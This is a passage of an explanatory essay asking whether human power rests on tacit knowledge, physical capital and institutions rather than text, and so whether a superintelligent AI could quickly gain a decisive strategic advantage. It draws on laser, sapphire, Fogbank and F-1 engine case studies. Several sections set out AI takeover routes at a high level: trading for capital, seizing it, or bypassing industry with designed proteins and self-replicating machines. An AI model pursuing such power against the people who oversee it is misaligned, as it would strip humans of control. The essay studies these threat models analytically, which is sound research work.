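# Accumulated culture as physical capital, institutions and supply chains rather than information

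## What would a machine that had read everything still lack?

Cumulative culture is the stock of knowledge, tools and practices that each generation inherits and adds to, so that it grows beyond what any one person could invent. Engineers can design a jet engine only because they build on earlier work. This helps explain why people live so differently from their Stone Age ancestors despite having much the same brains.

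Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, learn chiefly from text. If human power rests on an inheritance from earlier generations, it matters how much of that inheritance is written down. One view holds that most of it lies instead in factories, trained workforces, laws and supply chains (the linked firms and sites that turn raw materials into a finished product). A machine could then know everything in print and still be unable to make a steel bolt. Opponents answer that a capable enough agent would soon acquire the rest. The answer matters to people who study AI risk because some of them fear that a superintelligent system, one far better at thinking than any human, could quickly gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to dominate everyone else.

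### Four kinds of inheritance

Codified knowledge is knowledge written down as text, drawings, formulas or code, which others can copy without its author. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and sometimes cannot. Physical capital is anything people have made and use to produce other things, such as machines, buildings, power lines and mines. Institutions are the laws, organisations and shared expectations that govern how people cooperate, including the means of enforcing them. A paper mill depends on all four: drawings of the paper machine and recipes for the pulp, an experienced worker who can hear that a roller is about to fail, the machine itself, and contracts for wood that a court would enforce.

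Training on text captures codified knowledge best. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated. *AI as Social Technology* (Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) calls a language model a "coarse-graining" of its training text, a compressed summary that keeps the main patterns and drops most of the detail. Statistical models of this kind trade worse performance in rare situations for good average performance, and they may give no signal when they are in a rare situation. A model that can look up documents while it works will recover much of the lost detail, but not the codified knowledge that firms keep private, such as process settings, maintenance logs and the results of failed trials.

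A machine that had read everything would pick up tacit knowledge only where it had left traces in text. A repair manual may mention that experienced fitters tap a valve before replacing it, but a reader won't learn how hard to tap. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists other ways people inherit such knowledge. They copy habits and customs, learn directly from one another, and receive objects that have information built into them. Grace gives the example of a factory, whose owner can use the intellectual work of the people who built it but may not have that work in explicit form, let alone share it with readers on the internet. She thinks AI systems can probably use these channels too, if people allow them the options that a human newcomer has.

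Text can describe physical capital but cannot supply it. Nor can it supply a role in institutions. A model can learn contract law more thoroughly than most lawyers, but a contract has force because judges, bailiffs and trading partners act on it, and reading does not give the model a place among them. Grace observes that what a person can do in a modern society varies enormously with whether they have a job, a salary, citizenship or people who listen to them. She calls these "affordances", and people can decline to grant them to a machine.

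### The argument in premises

Its proponents put the argument in various ways, most of which reduce to this:

1. Humans owe their power mainly to what they inherit from earlier generations, and much less to the strength of individual brains.
2. Much of that inheritance is not text.
3. The parts that are not text take time to acquire, and usually the cooperation of other people.
4. So superhuman intelligence alone would not give an AI system a quick decisive strategic advantage.

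The words "alone" and "quick" limit the conclusion a good deal, since it still allows for AI systems that gain power over decades or are given it by people. The step from the third premise to the conclusion also depends on the assumption, often unstated, that a much better mind could neither drastically shorten the time needed nor do without the missing things.

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, made an early version of the case in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, quotes most of its argument. Chollet argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would improve itself in a runaway loop. Human intelligence, he wrote, is largely externalised,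 "contained not in our brain but in our civilization". A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with a single language, no writing and few intellectual challenges, and would have achieved little. By the same reasoning, a superhuman brain in a human body, placed in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart contemporary does. As evidence he pointed to people with exceptionally high IQs, who do not take over the world or solve its major problems.

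Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average twenty-first-century American who can get drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. He also gains from better coordination, since he has banks and instant messaging, while the most Alice might have is an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace adds that geniuses today live much like their average neighbours. Someone twice as clever as anyone else would get a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, but not technology twice as good.

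Several other writers reach the first premise by different arguments. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, separate intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technological artefacts. They note that human intelligence has not changed much. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and because an agent's performance generally does not survive a change of context, they conclude that this disposition belongs to the agent together with its tools, its language and the other agents around it. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl told an audience that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as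 a collective system. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has made a related argument based on institutions.

The most developed version comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They set intelligence aside as ill-defined, especially across species, and focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that modern humans are far more powerful than ancestral humans but biologically similar, so the difference must lie in knowledge, tools and technology. The fear of losing control over AI then involves two causal steps, in which rising capability gives AI systems power and that power leads to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising without limit, but they think people can intervene at the first step.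 Writers who fear superintelligence mostly give up on that step and try to make powerful systems benign.

They also doubt that AI will leave human performance far behind in many real-world tasks. They make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits accuracy and people are already near that limit. The distinction between capability and power does not depend on this prediction, since a machine could forecast better than anyone and still own nothing. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, disputes a different step in the argument, saying that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, it does not follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

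In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues that rulers are powerful because large numbers of people accept their authority and work with them. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, he remarks, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Inventive people can enrich a society and gain little themselves. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, while a Britain with many people like him built an empire. Patel does not deny that an AI could seek power or have a politician's skills, but he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, which he finds a better model than a single mind outthinking the world.

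All this makes a good case that culture explains the difference between Alice and Bob, but it is a weaker guide to what a much better brain would do. The comparison between the Stone Age and the present holds brains roughly constant and varies the culture they inherit, so it could not reveal a large effect of brains even if there were one. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to accumulate a culture and have not built one that puts rockets on the Moon. Yudkowsky makes this point repeatedly, and he answers Chollet's remark about people with high IQs in a similar way. He compares humans to cars of a single model, with the same engine and only small differences in size and trim. John von Neumann, the mathematician both sides use as their standard example of a genius, did not take over the world, but that is little evidence of what a mind that thinks a million times faster would do.

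### Three days of Go

Yudkowsky's main example is the board game Go. Human masters learn from a vast archive of past games and from stronger opponents, and nobody, however talented, could reinvent the art alone and then beat a professional. The program AlphaGo also started from the archive. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with no human games, played against itself for three days, and finished far above the human level. A machine could therefore master Go without the culture that human players had accumulated. Yudkowsky points out that civilisation also taught itself by something like self-play, since there were no aliens to learn from.

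More generally, he accepts that a learner mathematically needs some experience to get from broad assumptions to competence at a particular problem. But he argues that this does not mean the learner needs much experience, or that the learning takes three decades instead of three days.

The comparison with Go is reasonably fair for tacit knowledge. Skill at Go is largely tacit, since a master often cannot explain why a move is good, and AlphaGo Zero developed its own skill without learning from the masters. So one cannot assume that a machine must serve an apprenticeship with the people who hold a skill. But the conditions were unusually favorable, because the rules of Go fit on a page, the simulated game is identical to the real one, a practice game takes almost no time or material, and the final position settles who won. A trial run in a blast furnace uses up ore and coke and can go no faster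 than the chemistry allows, and a machine that practiced on a simulated furnace would learn the wrong lesson if the simulation left out some impurity in the ore.

The comparison with AlphaGo Zero gives no evidence that a machine could do without physical capital and institutions. A Go player needs no materials, suppliers, building permits or credit. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it ran on computer chips in a building with a power supply, all of which human industry had provided.

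The same limit applies to another of Yudkowsky's examples, the chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves in an online forum. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine inefficiently, which is surely right about choosing chess moves. But the Manhattan Project, an example Grace gives, took a hundred thousand people several years even with von Neumann's help, and much of that labour went into building and running plants.

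Yudkowsky allows that some physical constraints would remain. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster while their computers do not, and guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50. AI experiments run on computers, and the same reasoning would give a smaller factor in fields where experiments have to be built in steel and concrete. His point about quantities still holds, and it is the most useful one in the exchange. Chollet showed that intelligence depends on its surroundings, but went on as if he had also shown that this dependence is slow and difficult to satisfy. Yudkowsky showed that this does not follow, but he did not show that the dependence is quick or easy to satisfy, so the time and effort it takes still have to be measured.

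Grace also concedes that, at her best guess, AI systems easily do better than people at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating with one another. If so, the cultural account of human success may leave AI in a stronger position than the account that credits individual brains. A human specialist reads a small part of one literature in a lifetime and must then train a successor from the beginning, whereas a trained model can be copied whole. Grace also confines her doubts about rapid takeover to a small number of moderately superhuman systems. She thinks AI systems with the combined capacity of a million present-day civilisations could probably take over, and how much machine thinking there will be is an empirical question. Adding copies does less to overcome her argument about affordances, because a million copies without legal rights, wages or property have the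 same standing as one.

### Rebuild, use or bypass

An AI system with the codified knowledge and without the rest could make good the lack in three ways.

A machine that had read everything could rebuild the physical capital it lacked. Humanity took centuries to get from water wheels to chip factories, but spent most of that time finding out what to build, and a machine with the designs could skip that search. Yudkowsky asks why, if each technology opens the way to the next, a more powerful intelligence could not go through the sequence much faster. The answer depends on how much of the remaining time is spent thinking, which a machine can speed up, and how much is spent curing concrete, waiting for parts and running in equipment. It also depends on whether the designs contain enough information to build from.

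The machine could use existing capital, by trading for it or seizing it. It would then not need to build anything, and only the third premise's clause about cooperation would still apply. Grace expects trade by default. Most human power comes from buying a share of what society produces, so she thinks an AI would do better to sell its work than to assemble its own stock of technology. She sees an obstacle, however, because the proceeds would go to the system's owners unless people chose to pay the system. Yudkowsky suggests that a sufficiently capable AI might beat the stock market, though it would still need a trading account and sellers willing to deal with it. Seizure does not require consent at the moment of taking, but someone must still staff the power stations and deliver spare parts afterwards. The AI would have to keep people working or have machines that can replace them, and how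 soon such machines could exist is disputed.

Or it could bypass the existing industry with a different technology. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that can work out which protein will fold into any shape it wants. It could use this ability to design its own biology, and then build von Neumann machines, devices that make copies of themselves from raw materials. He sees no reason why it would keep depending on most of what the human economy produces. He argues that smart agents look for ways round bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy did not stop growing in 1200 for lack of wheat. This reply would damage the argument most, because it makes much of the inheritance unnecessary instead of supplying it. It also has the least historical precedent. An existing laboratory would have to make the first such proteins, with reagents that somebody sold and equipment that somebody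 maintained, so even this agent would depend on existing industry at first.

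## Can written instructions alone pass on a technical skill?

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge and developed it in his 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*. One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and the curvature needed to recover is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and reading the formula in a book does not teach someone to ride.

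Trade secrets and physical skills such as cycling both involve knowledge that no book contains, but for different reasons. An engineer who guards a trade secret could write it down, while written instructions alone can't teach someone to cycle. A machine that had read everything published would lack both kinds of knowledge, and its chances of acquiring what it lacks depend on how much industrial skill is of each kind.

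### Unwritten and unwritable

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has studied how physicists repeat one another's work since the early 1970s. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pick up by visiting a laboratory where an experiment already works:

- Concealed knowledge: the experts keep a trick to themselves, or a journal gives them no room to explain it.
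- Mismatched salience: a difficult experiment has countless features that might matter. The expert does not realise that the learner needs to hear about one of them, and the learner does not know to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge: the expert can show or point to something that words, diagrams and photographs fail to convey.
- Unrecognised knowledge: the expert does something that matters without realising that it matters, and a visitor copies the habit.
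- Uncognizable knowledge: people do something without knowing how, as when they form sentences in their native language, and others learn it only by apprenticeship and unconscious imitation.

In cases of concealed knowledge and mismatched salience, the missing information could have been written down but wasn't. Unrecognised knowledge can also be written down once somebody has worked out what it is. Ostensive knowledge is hard to put into words, though film or measurement might capture it. Only uncognizable knowledge cannot be written down at all, and Collins admits that this is the contentious category, since some philosophers expect science to explain even these abilities one day. He thinks the dispute makes little difference in practice, because new experiments always go through a stage when nobody fully understands them.

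He also describes three ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. Scientists learn what matters and write it down, the skill spreads through a community while remaining tacit, or somebody builds a device that does the delicate part automatically. In the last case, the skill is built into physical capital and the user no longer needs it.

### Seven laboratories and a laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how British physicists learned to build a new type of gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide (TEA) laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running early in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

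In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He found them by asking each laboratory to name others, a method called snowball sampling. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked research grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work, but found no more. He interviewed members of all seven laboratories in depth, and later visited the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

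Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had got one to work. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken in or sent out staff. Even then, they often failed at first and had to go back for more help. Some had tried to learn from a person who knew all the details but had never built the laser, and they also failed.

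In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained a typical failure. The laser needs a sudden burst of current through gas at ordinary air pressure. At that pressure the current tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt, instead of spreading evenly, so the burst must end before an arc can form. The current comes from a capacitor, which stores electric charge and can release it quickly. Every wire has inductance, which opposes changes in current, and a longer wire has more of it. When a voltage V drives a circuit of inductance L, the current at first rises at the rate V/L, so doubling the inductance halves the rate.

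A laser's circuit diagram shows the lead from the capacitor to the electrode as a line, without indicating that its length matters. People who worked from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a long lead up to the top electrode. The long lead had too much inductance, and the result looked like a laser but produced no beam. People who had visited a working laboratory built an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, because that was what they had seen. One sentence in a journal could have prevented the failure, but the builders did not yet understand that the leads' inductance mattered.

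Written information could also be too exact. One laboratory with a working laser gave out equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and left the impression that machinists had to follow them very closely, which one group found impossibly difficult. But another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

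Collins states two limits to his finding. The early papers were written to claim priority, and their authors held details back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always showed that its authors had done the thing but never gave enough detail for anyone else to do it. Competing laboratories similarly answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Some of the knowledge missing from the papers was therefore withheld rather than impossible to write down. In the 2021 interview, Collins remembered the information in the journals as very good, which fits the later articles better than the early ones.

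Collins also allows that someone could reinvent the laser without reading anything. A British and a French laboratory had a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians had theirs. He adds that he chose a new experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, so the case is little evidence of how common the problem is.

### Grease on a thread

The sapphire study is a better test of ostensive knowledge, because the Russians had published the main trick. Around 1980 a group at Moscow State University began to report unusually high measurements of the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire crystals. Q measures how slowly a vibration dies away. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the size of the vibration falls to about 37% of its starting value in Q/(πf) seconds. The small crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so at the highest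 Russian figure, 4 × 10⁸, the fall took nearly an hour. Until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, which corresponds to less than seven minutes. Physicists wanted to know sapphire's Q because the material looked promising for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors.

The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and watches it with a laser. Any energy that escapes into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the crystal's Q look lower than it is. The Russians' book mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. It did not give the right amount, and the experimenters could not put it into words. Too much fat made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip.

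In 1998 physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a member of the Russian team, whom Collins calls Chekhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group continued to fail into 1999, partly because the crystal Chekhov had left them was poor. They kept trying because working beside him had convinced them that he was honest and extremely skilled. He came back that summer, and after another week they measured a Q above 10⁸. A member of the group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

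They had learned two ways of greasing the thread. One was to hang the crystal in a thicker thread rubbed with lard, which left a thin track of fat, and then rehang it in fine silk along the same track. The other was to run the silk across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear, which worked only for people with the right sort of skin. They had also learned to doubt a disappointing result. They would once have accepted a Q that came out the same several times in a morning, but Chekhov went on making tiny adjustments for days.

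The twenty-year delay overstates how long the skill took to pass on. Collins attributes only part of the delay to tacit knowledge, and the Cold War had kept Russian and Western physicists apart. Once the two groups met, the transfer took about a year and three weeks of working together.

### More patience or better documents

A more patient experimenter might well have succeeded with the sapphire unaided. Each run produced a number that showed whether a small change had helped, and in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported its own replication with a tungsten wire. But runs were slow. The Glasgow group spent two and a half hours pumping out the chamber each time, until Chekhov showed them that a poorer vacuum would do for most trials. Even a patient AI system would have to wait for the pump, though it could run several chambers at once.

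The laser gave a patient builder less feedback. It produces no beam whether a lead is slightly or much too long, so shortening the lead a little seems to change nothing. With twenty features that might matter and two settings for each, there are more than a million combinations to try. Theory can narrow the search, because an engineer who measured the burst of current and saw it rising too slowly would have suspected inductance. One of the laser's developers told Collins that the difficult part was the same black art that went into building radar transmitters. The missing knowledge may therefore have existed in a neighbouring trade, where someone who had read very widely would have had a better chance of finding it.

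Fuller documentation would have dealt with concealed knowledge, and with mismatched salience where the writer could guess what a stranger needed to hear. A later article on the laser included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to build from it first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. For sapphire, somebody could in principle have weighed the grease and published the figure. Collins recommends that scientific papers state how many attempts the first success took and how many a practised experimenter still needs, so that readers know how long to persevere before deciding that the result is false.

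Fifty years after the British laboratories struggled with TEA lasers, Hackaday's *How about a nice cuppa TEA laser* (2020) described them as very easy for hobbyists to make. The comparison is loose, since the home-made versions use air or nitrogen instead of carbon dioxide, and the hobbyist in the article demonstrates his designs on video. Still, it suggests that much of the knowledge that was tacit in 1971 was tacit only because it was new.

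### A weapon design from open sources

The Nth Country Experiment is the best-known evidence that written information can be enough. In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore tested whether a country with no experience of nuclear weapons could design one from public information. It gave the task to a few physicists with recent doctorates, no background in weapons and no access to secret material. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory judged credible.

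So a design can be passed on in writing, even when governments are trying to prevent it. But the physicists had more than text to work from. They had the habits of thought they learned during their doctorates, and they could describe a test on paper and receive a result. They also did not have to manufacture anything, so the experiment gives no evidence about that stage, where the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi have argued that tacit knowledge matters a good deal. A sound design can still fail when it is built, as the laser builders' did because of a piece of wire.

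### Novices in a laboratory

All these cases involve a handful of trained physicists who chose how to learn. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no teacher. Seventy-six of them could use the internet but no AI tools, while the other 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The five tasks included accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

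The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI models completed it (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, a range compatible with no effect, considerable harm or a large benefit. The researchers had expected far more people to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

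People with AI models tended to do better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of those without models, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). They also succeeded about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

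The group without models is at least as informative about written instructions. More than half of these beginners kept human cells alive and multiplying through three rounds of transfer without a teacher. Biologists usually learn this skill from a mentor, and the researchers had expected it to be harder. But the beginners had more than text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, as one would expect if film can convey some of the knowledge that is usually taught by showing. Film can also be copied as easily as text, and a machine can learn from it.

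Not all of the failures came from a lack of manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models for the DNA task. The notebooks showed that only 29 people with AI models had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right materials, and because only 12 finished, lack of manual skill had looked like the obstacle. Among the 29, the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%, though people who planned correctly were perhaps more able in general. The models had often given wrong advice, which is a shortage of codified knowledge.

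Newer models may therefore do better. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions, and expect that a future trial could find a larger benefit. Even with better advice, people would still have to learn the slower skills. Jia, Bostock and Mak estimate in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people pick up basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but need years to learn to diagnose failures that no document covers.

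### Machines that learn by experiment

An AI system that ran its own laboratory could look for unrecognised knowledge without visiting anyone, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but it would need to choose good experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them for the next step. It scored their answers against what the laboratory had decided, and the best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The score is a rough guide, since the laboratory's choice may not have been the best. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. This resembles mismatched salience, because they knew the relevant fact but did not see that it mattered.

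An AI system would also need equipment to carry out the experiments. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, *Scientific American*, September 2026), the Stanford data scientist James Zou says that automated laboratories can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be prohibitively expensive. Hall also reports a survey of 637 scientists in which 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown over the past two years. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) writes that laboratories have confirmed findings produced by AI systems, but that examples of the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, are still often anecdotal. She contrasts mathematics, where a program can check a candidate answer almost instantly and at almost no cost, with biology, where a test is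 slow and expensive and settles only part of the question.

If an automated laboratory did master a difficult procedure, the skill would be far easier to pass on than Chekhov's was. The settings and control software would be files, so a second laboratory with identical equipment could use them without anyone visiting the first, even if nobody could put the skill into words. But if the second laboratory had a different pump or a new batch of thread, it might have to go back to trial and error.

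## Why do industries lose abilities when the drawings survive?

The laser builders and the sapphire group were learning a skill that was new to them, from people who sometimes had reasons to withhold details. An organisation that wants to resume making something it made for years is in a better position. It knows that the product works, no rival is holding back the details, and it has at least some of the old paperwork. If it still struggles, either the paperwork must have left something out or the organisation lacks something that paperwork could never have supplied.

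### An impurity that nobody recorded

In 2000 the United States began work on refurbishing the W76, a warhead that submarines carry, and needed new supplies of a secret material code-named Fogbank. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had made it until 1989. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, had few records of the process. Almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The production buildings were gone, apart from a pilot plant with a few machines for making test quantities.

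NNSA saw the danger from the start and planned to open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before the first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007. The plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility on the site in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. Late in the project, NNSA also told the contractor to meet stricter nuclear safety rules. In March 2007, the final batches of Fogbank turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort called Code Blue did not fix them in time, and the first warhead came a year late, in September 2008.

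GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. Solving the production problems took $22 million and developing a substitute material took $23 million. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant in Texas on standby and maintained its technicians' skills while they had nothing to assemble. The total excludes the cost of building the new Fogbank plant and is only about 2% of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the whole W76 programme to cost.

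Los Alamos, the laboratory responsible for the warhead's nuclear components, explained the fault in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. The original purification process left an impurity that slightly altered the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that alteration. Nobody had documented the impurity, tested for it or controlled it. The new purification methods removed more of it, which made the product worse. The investigators then worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount.

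Collins would class this as unrecognised knowledge, but it is an extreme case because it was not even a habit that a visitor could have copied. The retired workers could not have explained it either. The common claim that the United States forgot how to make Fogbank is only half right, because the old plant had got the right result without anyone knowing why. A cleaner ingredient could have caused the same failure in a plant that had never closed. The surviving records did contain a clue, because the original scientists had noted similar failures.

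Some observers attribute the episode more to poor management than to lost knowledge. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, judged that NNSA had managed Fogbank production badly, and by then regarded the problem as solved. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, a campaign group's comment on the Los Alamos article, concludes that NNSA only had to give the work some emphasis. That somewhat understates the difficulty, since Code Blue gave Fogbank top priority across the laboratories and plants and still missed its deadline six months later. But NNSA had stopped funding the pilot plant in 2003 to pay for other warheads, and so lost time in which it might have found the fault cheaply.

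### A rocket engine in twenty volumes

Five F-1 engines lifted the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The plans for the engine survive, despite a popular story that NASA lost them. Rocketdyne, which built the engine, also ran a programme to preserve its knowledge of how to produce it. The Space Review reports that the programme left twenty volumes on subjects such as the valves, the injector and assembly.

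Around 2012, NASA engineers in Huntsville, Alabama, were considering large kerosene engines for a new rocket, but none of them had real experience with engines of that size. SpaceWar quotes Nick Case, one of the engineers, as saying that they pulled the F-1 drawings and data packages and studied an engine they had in storage. They took that engine apart and scanned every piece.

The drawings did not fully describe the engines as built. 3D Systems' *Reigniting the F-1 Apollo Engine with Geomagic 3D Scanning Solutions*, published by a company that took part in the scanning, calls the blueprints incomplete. This is compatible with the twenty volumes, because Rocketdyne's workers built each engine by hand and each had quirks that nobody wrote down. On one injector, the plate that sprays fuel into the engine, a worker had started drilling a hole in the wrong place, stopped, and drilled it in the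 right one. Rocketdyne kept the plate. Its staff evidently knew which flaws an engine could tolerate, much as staff at one laser laboratory knew that banister rail would work for electrodes.

Other information was missing from the drawings because nobody had ever known it. Early F-1s tended to explode on the test stand because the burning propellant began to swirl. Through trial and error, the designers found a pattern of metal barriers on the injector plate that stopped this, but they never found out whether it was the best pattern.

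Much of what the NASA team lacked was equipment, materials and a place to test the engine. The special tools for opening the engine had disappeared, so the team scanned one awkward bolt and printed a metal tool for it, all in less than half a day. The rubber and plastic seals had hardened or rotted, and replacing them took a lot of chemistry because plastics had changed since the 1960s. NASA had converted the old test stand to other uses, and Huntsville had grown so much that firing a whole F-1 there would probably have blown out windows across the city.

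The team settled for the gas generator, a small burner that drives the engine's pumps. *Blast from the Past*, Space.com's report on the tests, records a 20-second firing on 10 January 2013, and the team carried out eleven firings in its first series. A small group had got one part of the engine working again within months by borrowing the original hardware. Nobody went on to build a complete new F-1, so the cost of full recovery is unknown. Rocketdyne and a partner proposed a successor with 40 parts in the combustion chamber and nozzle instead of 5,600, but NASA stayed with solid-fuel boosters.

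### Production lines after a gap in orders

When the Cold War ended, the United States stopped making new warheads and began extending the lives of old ones. The W87, which the Peacekeeper missile carried, was the first to be refurbished. The warheads and the design laboratories still existed, but the work ran about two years late and more than $300 million over its expected cost, a cost overrun over four times that of Fogbank. GAO's explanation does not mention a forgotten material.

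GAO mainly blames weak management and unclear leadership, but it also cites safety problems, technician training and the difficulty of restarting an "atrophied production complex". The $300 million is therefore an upper limit on what the gap in orders cost. NNSA warned in its own review that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. It had made that assumption about Fogbank in 2000, when it dropped the idea of a substitute.

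NNSA had a smaller version of the problem with the B61 bomb. It had planned to reuse a plastic part from the old bombs, but the part failed tests under certain conditions, and nobody made the plastic any more. NNSA spent $11 million on an alternative that would not hold its shape. Then the military discovered that the test condition causing the trouble came from a 1960s requirement that no longer applied. NNSA could use the old plastic after all, and took it from bombs it was dismantling. A cut in the stockpile also helped. NNSA finished on schedule, but it refurbished less than a third of the bombs it had planned, at almost twice the unit cost.

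NNSA never recovered the ability to make the plastic. It found that it could manage with the remaining supply, as the engineers in Huntsville did with two old engines, but this solution works only until the supply runs out.

### What had gone missing

Unrecorded practice was only one cause of these losses. It explains the impurity in Fogbank and the quirks of the F-1, and it is a lack of knowledge in the ordinary sense.

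When an industry's workers disperse, it loses their unwritten knowledge. Even with perfect manuals, it would still need to find and train replacements. An F-1 rocket engine had thousands of welds, some of which took a day each, so building one required trained welders however good the instructions were.

Suppliers and tooling disappear because keeping them costs money when nobody is buying, and written records do little to replace them either. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores in today's American warheads. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes what the plant left behind when production ended in 1989: hundreds of boxes of reports, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical illustrations, in a vault in Denver. Fogbank's makers would have benefited from such an archive, but it does not supply the plant needed to use it.

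Standards also change, so even complete instructions can describe something that nobody is allowed to build or able to certify. The stricter safety rules at Oak Ridge required equipment that could withstand earthquakes and bad weather. The end of American underground nuclear tests in 1992 made a substitute for Fogbank harder to certify. The Navy preferred Fogbank because it had already been tested in real explosions, and in 2000 the computer simulations at Los Alamos were too crude to show that another material would behave the same way.

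GAO says the Fogbank plant's late opening almost exactly matches the delay in the whole programme. On that reading, construction and safety disputes caused the year's delay, and NNSA could have solved the chemical problem on time with two full years of practice. But it needed those two years because of the chemical problem.

### Could a weapon be uninvented?

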